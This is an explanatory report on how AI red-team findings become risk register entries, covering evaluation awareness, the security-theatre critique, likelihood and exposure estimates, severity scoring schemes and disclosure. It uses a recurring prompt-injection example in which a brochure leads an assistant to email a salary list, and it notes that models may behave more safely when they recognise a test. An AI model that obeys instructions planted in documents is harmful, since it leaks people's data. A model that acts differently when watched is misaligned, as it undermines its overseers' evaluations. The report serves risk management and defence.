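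Part of the disagreement may come from treating several abilities as one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what a model learned about tests in training can make it behave more safely even when it never mentions one. Counting the remarks in which models say they suspect a test therefore gives only a minimum for how often they recognise one.

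Testers can make models less likely to recognise a test by building it from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to a coding agent and had each model redo the last step, with another model simulating the tools. Its monitor flagged 34 serious actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of these runs, against 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced suspicion of a test, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. Recognition is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement, although unspoken recognition could explain some of it.

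### The charge of "security theater"

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues warned that AI red-teaming was close to security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They were criticising the way companies and policymakers offered it as an answer to every risk. All six exercises they studied had found problematic behaviour, but none had led to a decision not to release the model. Developers often gave too little detail about their fixes for outsiders to tell whether they had dealt with the problems. Testers with limited time sometimes kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder attacks may have gone untested.

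The best reply comes from the same study, which found that in every case red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A developer can also fix a flaw before releasing the model, so a release doesn't prove that it ignored the testers. The researchers acknowledge that they could study only what companies had published. Their objection was to the claims people made for red-teaming, and they proposed a list of questions to make exercises more useful. These include what level of risk is acceptable, whether anyone could reproduce the exercise, who must make the repairs and how they will check that the repairs work.

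Practice has since improved in some of these respects. According to CSET, the public exercise at DEF CON in 2024 was "less flashy and more procedural" than the one in 2023, and imitated a realistic evaluation instead of collecting one-off prompts. The GPT-6 Astra system card gives confidence intervals for some jailbreak tests, reports results for different numbers of attempts, and includes attacks from programs that OpenAI had not used in training. It also includes outside testers' doubts about their own results. OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass alignment tests before employees can use them widely, so a bad result can at least delay that use.

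Outsiders still can't always check whether a repair worked. In 2026 AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI was unable to properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of the repair.

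## How does a finding become a risk register entry?

A risk register is an organisation's list of its known risks, each with a rating, an owner, a response and a status. A red team's report lists failures that happened in a test. To turn one of those failures into a register entry, the organisation has to work out how likely it is in ordinary use, how much harm it would cause, who must deal with it and by when.

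If a failure is serious and easy to stop, an organisation can stop it before writing the register entry. In *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) advise organisations to deal with obvious problems before they finish the register. For example, if testers show that a supplier's brochure can make a company's AI assistant email out the salary list, the company could switch off the assistant's outgoing email that afternoon and write the entry the next day.

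### Reproducing and describing the failure

Someone other than the original tester should try to reproduce the failure, using the same model version, settings, documents and permissions. This is easier if the tester took good notes. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's outside testers usually record the prompt, the answer, the type of problem, a risk level and their reasons for choosing it. For the assistant, the tester would also need to keep the brochure, the employee's request and the log of outgoing mail.

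A failure that nobody can reproduce may still be real but rare. Ordinary software has such failures too. Spring and Bawa cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault was a race condition, in which a program carries out operations in the wrong order, and such faults are often hard to reproduce. A company should keep an unreproduced finding on file and record how many times it tried to reproduce it.

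The next step is to describe the risk as a cause, an event and a consequence. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) explains that a statement like "I'm worried about floods" is too vague to analyse. Its improved example describes a hurricane that causes a storm surge, which floods the data centre, damages important servers and costs the organisation revenue. "Prompt injection" is just as vague. A more useful description would be: "Because the assistant can follow instructions in outside documents, a stranger could get it to email them the salary list, exposing employees to fraud and costing the company money."

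Each part of that sentence suggests a different remedy. The company could screen documents for instructions (the cause), stop the assistant from emailing strangers (the event), or prepare to warn employees quickly (the consequence).

### One entry or a hundred?

A red team may find dozens of brochures that work, and a separate entry for each would make the register's other entries hard to find. One way to avoid this is to separate classes of flaw from individual instances. Sinha and colleagues take as their model two cybersecurity catalogues that do this, Common Weakness Enumeration for classes and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures for instances.

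The company could have one class called "outside documents can control the assistant" and list two instances under it: the salary-list attack and an attack in which a calendar invitation gets the assistant to forward a contract. Without the class, the company may block one brochure and think it has solved the problem, but it also needs the instances to tell whether anything has improved.

The company can group attacks by whether the same repair would stop them. A false account number on the page of suppliers' bank details belongs in a different class from attacks that contain instructions, because a filter that looks for instructions would not catch it.

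Some combinations of risks also need their own entry. NIST's example is a website failure and a help desk failure, which may do more damage together than separately. For the assistant, an example might be a malicious brochure that arrives while the employee who approves outgoing emails has forty requests waiting.

### Risks nobody had listed

NIST suggests looking for risks twice, starting once from what the organisation most needs to protect and once from known threats and weaknesses. Both methods rely on what people already know. The company's register might include "an employee opens a payroll document without permission" because someone thought of payroll as a set of documents. Nobody would have listed the risk that the assistant reveals one person's salary by giving the average for a department with only one employee.

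Open-ended red-teaming can find new risks to add to the register because the testers choose what to try. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) includes it among its methods for identifying risks, along with reviewing published research and modelling how harm could come about. A structured test, with subjects and threat models chosen in advance, mostly improves the ratings of risks already in the register.

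A new entry's ratings will usually be unreliable at first, since one tester's discovery gives little idea of how often the problem occurs. The company can then run a structured test to measure how often it does. In this case, testers might ask for pay averages, totals and rankings in departments of different sizes and count how many answers reveal someone's pay.

### From a success rate to a likelihood

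The brochure attack worked in 12 of 400 attempts, so the chance that a single attempt succeeds is 3 per cent. The register entry has to give the chance that the salary list leaks within a set period, such as a year, which also depends on whether anyone attacks.

Quinn and colleagues show how to combine probability and loss, using the example of a health information system with 12,000 records. Its owners think there is a 70 per cent chance that a criminal group will target them and, based partly on their own testing, a 30 per cent chance that the attack would succeed. Multiplying these gives a 21 per cent chance of a loss. The loss would be $1.3 million if the attackers destroyed the data and $2.5 million if they disclosed it, so the exposure (probability times loss) is between $273,000 and $525,000.

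It is easy to leave out one of the probabilities. In another of their examples, Quinn and colleagues multiply a 60 per cent chance that someone will attack a payroll system by the $2 million that a successful attack would cost, and get an exposure of $1.2 million. That assumes every attack succeeds. If only 30 per cent did, the exposure would be $360,000.

Suppose the company's security staff think there is a 25 per cent chance that someone will try the brochure attack in the next year, and that the attacker would make 20 attempts. If each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 45.6 per cent, so the likelihood of a leak that year is 0.25 × 0.456, or 11.4 per cent. The staff estimate that a leak would cost the company $400,000. About $150,000 of this would go on investigating the leak and helping employees protect themselves, and the rest on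 fines, legal claims and replacing staff who leave. The exposure is 0.114 × $400,000, or about $46,000 a year.

The 25 per cent chance of an attack is the least certain number in this calculation. Uncertainty in the red team's success rate puts the likelihood of a leak between 7 and 16 per cent, but varying the chance of an attack from 5 to 75 per cent moves that likelihood from about 2 to 34 per cent. The company would therefore learn more by asking similar firms how often they receive such documents than by paying for another 400 attempts. Quinn and colleagues recommend varying the inputs in this way, which is called sensitivity analysis, to find out which assumptions matter most.

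### The entry before and after the fix

NIST's sample register has the 12 fields shown below. The figures in the last column come from a retest in which the same attack failed all 400 times.

| Field | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 27 | 27 |
| Priority | High | Moderate |
| Risk description | Because the assistant can follow instructions in outside documents, a stranger could get it to email him the salary list, exposing employees to fraud and costing the company money | Unchanged |
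| Risk category | Outside documents can control the assistant | Unchanged |
| Likelihood (one year) | 11.4%: a 25% chance of an attack, times a 45.6% chance that one of 20 tries works (3% each) | At most 3.5%: a 25% chance of an attack, times a 14% chance that one of 20 tries works (0.75% each) |
| Impact | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Exposure | About $46,000 | At most about $14,000 |
| Response type | Mitigate | Mitigate further |
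| Response cost | $12,000 a year | $8,000, once |
| Response description | Screen outside documents for instructions | Block outgoing email while the assistant has an outside document open |
| Risk owner | Head of IT | Head of IT |
| Status | Open; filter due 13 February | Open; filter passed retest 20 February; email block due 13 March |

The impact stays the same because the filter makes a leak less likely without making it less harmful. The "at most" figures are 95 per cent upper limits for this brochure only.

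NIST keeps the register short by moving supporting material into a separate risk detail record. That record would hold the brochure, the test conditions, the names of the people involved, the assumptions behind the 25 per cent and the date of the next review.

The risk owner answers for the risk and needs the authority to spend money or restrict the product. An engineer may do the work, but an engineer who also owned the risk might know exactly what to change and be unable to delay the launch.

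Organisations usually choose among four responses to a risk. The company could mitigate the risk, as it does here, or avoid it by removing the assistant's access to payroll. It could transfer some of the cost to an insurer, though employees' salaries would still be public. Or it could accept the risk and do nothing more.

The deadline should depend on how large the exposure is and whether a temporary measure is in place. Quinn and colleagues point out that fixing a flaw too quickly is also risky. A filter installed overnight might block half the company's genuine invoices, and employees might then bypass it by pasting the text into the assistant themselves.

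### Retesting and residual risk

A retest should start with the original attack under the original conditions, so that the two rates are comparable. The testers should then try new wordings and new hiding places, such as a spreadsheet or a picture. They should also check that the assistant still does its ordinary work, because a filter that blocks every outside document would pass the first two tests.

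Residual risk is the risk that remains after a mitigation. NIST distinguishes the actual residual risk from the target, which is how much risk the organisation is willing to keep. Senior managers set the target by stating a general appetite for risk and then a narrower, measurable tolerance. In NIST's example, the appetite is that email should be available for most of the day, and the tolerance is that no interruption in core hours may last more than five minutes.

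Suppose the company's managers will tolerate a 1 per cent chance a year that payroll data leaks through the assistant. The filter brings the upper limit down to 3.5 per cent, which is still too high. The testers could run more attempts to try to show that the true figure is lower. About 1,500 without a success would bring the limit below 1 per cent, but still only for that brochure. The second measure in the table, a block on outgoing email, is a better use of money because it doesn't depend on the wording of the attack.

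Even after the assistant passes a retest, the company should repeat it whenever the supplier updates the model or somebody gives the assistant a new power. Ahmad and colleagues note that findings recorded in a standard format are easier to add to a developer's regular safety tests, so the brochure could become one of the checks that every new version has to pass.

### Whose losses count?

NIST designed this register for cybersecurity, and it measures impact by the effect on the organisation and its objectives. The $400,000 includes the harm to an employee whose salary becomes public only to the extent that the company has to compensate or replace her. For some AI products, most of the harm falls on people outside the organisation. The developer may lose nothing if a chatbot deepens a teenager's despair and nobody connects the two.

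NIST's separate AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is broader and includes harm to individuals, communities and the environment. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing covers who is responsible and supplies the register entry's owner and risk tolerance. Mapping covers the product's setting and the people it could harm, and supplies the entry's description. Red-teaming is part of measuring. Managing covers priorities, responses and the record of remaining risk.

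The framework doesn't prescribe a register, so a company can use the cybersecurity one and add a field for harm to others. For the salary list, this field might read "640 employees; possible fraud and harassment; cannot be undone". The company should rate the field separately instead of converting it to dollars, because a low dollar figure for other people's suffering would make the entry look minor.

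### Four ways to rate severity

Many organisations give a flaw a severity label from a published scheme instead of estimating losses in money, because this is quicker and makes flaws easier to compare. Four kinds of scheme are relevant to AI, and none was designed to measure everything a register needs.

Cybersecurity teams usually score a flaw from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, labels scores of 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. The base score depends on how an attacker would reach the flaw and what it would do to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says the base score measures severity, not risk, and should not be used alone. Assessors can add information about current attacks and the organisation's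 own systems. But the base score does not account for a chatbot encouraging self-harm, or for an attack working 3 per cent of the time.

Microsoft (2023) extended its severity ratings to AI so that outside researchers and its engineers could discuss reports in the same terms. Microsoft rates a prompt injection critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data without that user doing anything, and important, one level lower, if the user has to do something first. The brochure attack would probably be rated important, because an employee has to ask for a summary. Data poisoning is rated critical if the model's output affects other users and low if it affects only the attacker.

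Microsoft assesses harmful content separately, so a jailbreak that produces a fraudulent letter gets no rating from this table. Persuading a model to reveal its developer's hidden instructions is out of scope. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but the table doesn't show how much this affects the rating.

OWASP has a scoring system for AI agents, and Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026) dates version 0.8 to March. It starts with the CVSS score and adds points for features that could make an attack worse, such as acting without approval, using powerful tools or keeping memories between sessions. There are ten such features, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The formula is:

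(CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × features/10 × threat) × mitigation

The threat value is 0.97 when someone has demonstrated a working attack. The mitigation value is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection. If the brochure flaw has a CVSS score of 7.0 and the assistant scores 6 out of 10 for its features, the added points are 3 × 0.6 × 0.97, or about 1.7, for a total of 8.7. The filter counts as partial protection, which lowers the score to 7.3, but that is still high.

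This method usefully directs attention to the assistant's powers. When most of a score comes from the added points, OWASP advises restricting the agent rather than concentrating on the technical flaw. But the formula has no input for a measured success rate. A filter that cut the rate from 3 per cent to 0.75 per cent would get the same 0.83 as one that cut it to 0.01 per cent, if the assessor judged both to be partial. Even the strongest protection reduces the score by only a third, to 5.9 in this example. OWASP limits the reduction on the grounds that no mitigation can fully account for how agents behave, but it calls the limit provisional and plans to adjust it as evidence comes in.

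Developers of the most capable models use risk tiers in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, has a "High" tier for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and a "Critical" tier for those that could open up new ones. Severe harm means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These tiers rate a model's capabilities, so developers can use them to decide which safeguards it needs before release, but they don't help in deciding how soon to fix a particular flaw, such as the brochure flaw.

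| Scheme | What it rates | The brochure flaw | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | Technical harm from a flaw | 7.0 (assumed) | Likelihood of attack; harmful content; success rate |
| Microsoft | Security impact of an AI flaw | Probably important | Harmful content; the owner's losses |
| OWASP | A flaw plus the agent's powers | 8.7, or 7.3 with the filter | Success rate; the owner's losses |
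| Developers' tiers | A model's most dangerous abilities | No rating | Individual flaws; everyday harm |

### Why 2 × 5 can be worse than 4 × 3

Organisations often rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. A coloured grid called a risk matrix then shows whether the result counts as low, medium or high risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) says these grids are popular because they are simple, have traffic-light colours and can be used with little or no data.

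Multiplying likelihood by severity can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose one risk has a likelihood of 2, meaning a 5 per cent chance, and a severity of 5, meaning a loss of $10 million. Its score is 10. Another risk has a likelihood of 4, meaning a 50 per cent chance, and a severity of 3, meaning a loss of $100,000. Its score is 12, so it ranks higher, even though its expected loss is $50,000 and the first risk's is $500,000.

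This happens because the scores show only the order of the levels. Going from a likelihood of 2 to 4 doubles the score, while the probability in this example rises tenfold. Going from a severity of 3 to 5 raises the score by two-thirds, while the loss rises a hundredfold. If every step on both scales were a tenfold increase, the scores would work like logarithms. A company could then rank its risks roughly correctly by adding the scores instead of multiplying them, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

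Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical one may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of risks. The grids can be worse than guessing when frequent risks tend to be mild and severe ones rare. For example, suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the two always add up to 0.75. A risk with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is rated medium because its frequency is high, but the product of the two is only 0.065. A risk with a frequency of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, but its product is 0.14. In this example, every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low.

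Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked whether this happens in practice. They used Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, where the severe ones were indeed much rarer. The grid put the real infections in the right order, although its low category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. It made the error Cox described only when they added invented infections based on a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that people should use a risk matrix to inform decisions but not to make them.

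That is mildly reassuring for public health, but 12 infections are a small sample, and the researchers had to judge severity themselves. AI risks probably do have the pattern that causes trouble, since chatbots often give slightly bad advice but would very rarely help someone make a weapon. A company with usable estimates of probability and loss should rank its risks by those estimates and use the coloured grid only to present the result. Average losses can mislead too, because a company that couldn't survive losing $10 million should worry more about a 5 per cent chance of that loss than about a certain loss of $500,000, even though the average is the same.

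### When people disagree about a rating

The red team may call the brochure flaw critical while the product manager calls it minor. Cox warns that different users of a risk matrix may give the same risk opposite ratings. The red team and the product manager can resolve their disagreement more easily if they discuss the facts separately from the judgments. They can check the mail log to see whether the list went out, and use the results of the 400 attempts to see how often. They may then find that they disagree only about how many people would try the attack, which the red team never measured.

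For the remaining judgments, Quinn and colleagues recommend asking several people for a range instead of a single number. In one exercise, security leaders put the chance of an attack between 50 and 70 per cent. Training can also reduce overconfidence. For example, people can learn to ask themselves whether they would bet $100 that the true value falls inside their range, and to widen the range if they hesitate.

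If the two sides still disagree, the register can include both ratings with the reasons for each. Somebody has to choose which rating sets the deadline, and that could be a senior manager outside the project. It shouldn't be the manager whose launch depends on a low rating, or the testing firm alone if a serious finding would bring it more work. With both ratings in the register, a later reader could see whether the senior manager overruled the testers.

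### Accepting a risk

A company can reasonably accept a risk when the remedy would cost more than the harm. If the email block in the example cost $300,000 instead of $8,000, it would be hard to justify for an exposure of at most $14,000 a year. But the managers would then have to admit that the risk exceeded their own 1 per cent tolerance, and either raise the tolerance or remove the assistant's access to payroll.

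When someone accepts a risk, the entry should give their name, their reason and a review date. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the company accepted the risk or forgot about it. The entry should also list changes that would reopen the decision, such as a more capable model. Without that list, a decision can outlast the conditions that justified it, as happened with open internet access in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests.

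Accepting a risk is harder to justify when other people bear it. The company's managers can decide to risk the company's money, but the employees on the salary list have no say in the decision. Telling them what the assistant can access would at least let them object.

### Telling other companies

The company that finds the brochure flaw probably didn't build the model, and other businesses may use the same assistant. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the supplier privately, the supplier and any other affected firms prepare a fix, and they publish the details on an agreed date. Each firm then writes its own register entry, because the same flaw can cause different losses at different firms.

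OpenAI patched a training-data flaw that later Google models shared. Without coordination between firms, OpenAI could have closed the entry in its own register while the same class of flaw was still open across the industry. The flaw's severity could also have differed between the two companies. Under Microsoft's scheme, reconstructing training data is rated important if the data is confidential, moderate if it is for general business use, and low if it is public.

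Disclosure is harder when no complete fix exists, because anyone who waits for a patch before publishing might never publish. Sinha and colleagues expect such flaws to need longer timetables and more organisations to coordinate, especially for models that anyone can download. One solution would be to warn other firms about the class of flaw immediately, without the text of a working attack, and to set a date for publishing the rest whether or not a fix is ready. Attackers might learn something from the warning, but firms that don't know about the flaw can't restrict their own assistants.

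### How often do findings lead to fixes?

No leading AI developer seems to publish how many of its red teams' findings it has fixed, how long the fixes took or how many of the fixes held up when retested. The evidence is mainly individual cases. For example, Anthropic restructured its safeguards, and Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI strengthened DALL-E's filters against visual synonyms before release. These cases show that findings can lead to changes, but companies have more reason to publicise the flaws they fixed than the ones they didn't. Outsiders also can't always confirm reported fixes, as with OpenAI's repair of the GPT-5.5 jailbreak.

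A company that keeps a register already has most of the missing figures. It could publish how many findings it received at each level of severity, and how many it fixed on time, accepted or had to reopen, without revealing how any attack works. The breakdown by severity matters because a company that closed 90 of 100 findings might have left the ten worst open.

The company can also use the register to check how accurate its estimates are. Quinn and colleagues recommend comparing forecasts with what later happened, which they say is common in finance but rare in cybersecurity. If a company has 40 unrelated risks, each with an estimated likelihood of 10 per cent a year, about four should occur in a typical year. If 12 do, its estimates are probably too low, and some of the risks it accepted may be larger than it thought.
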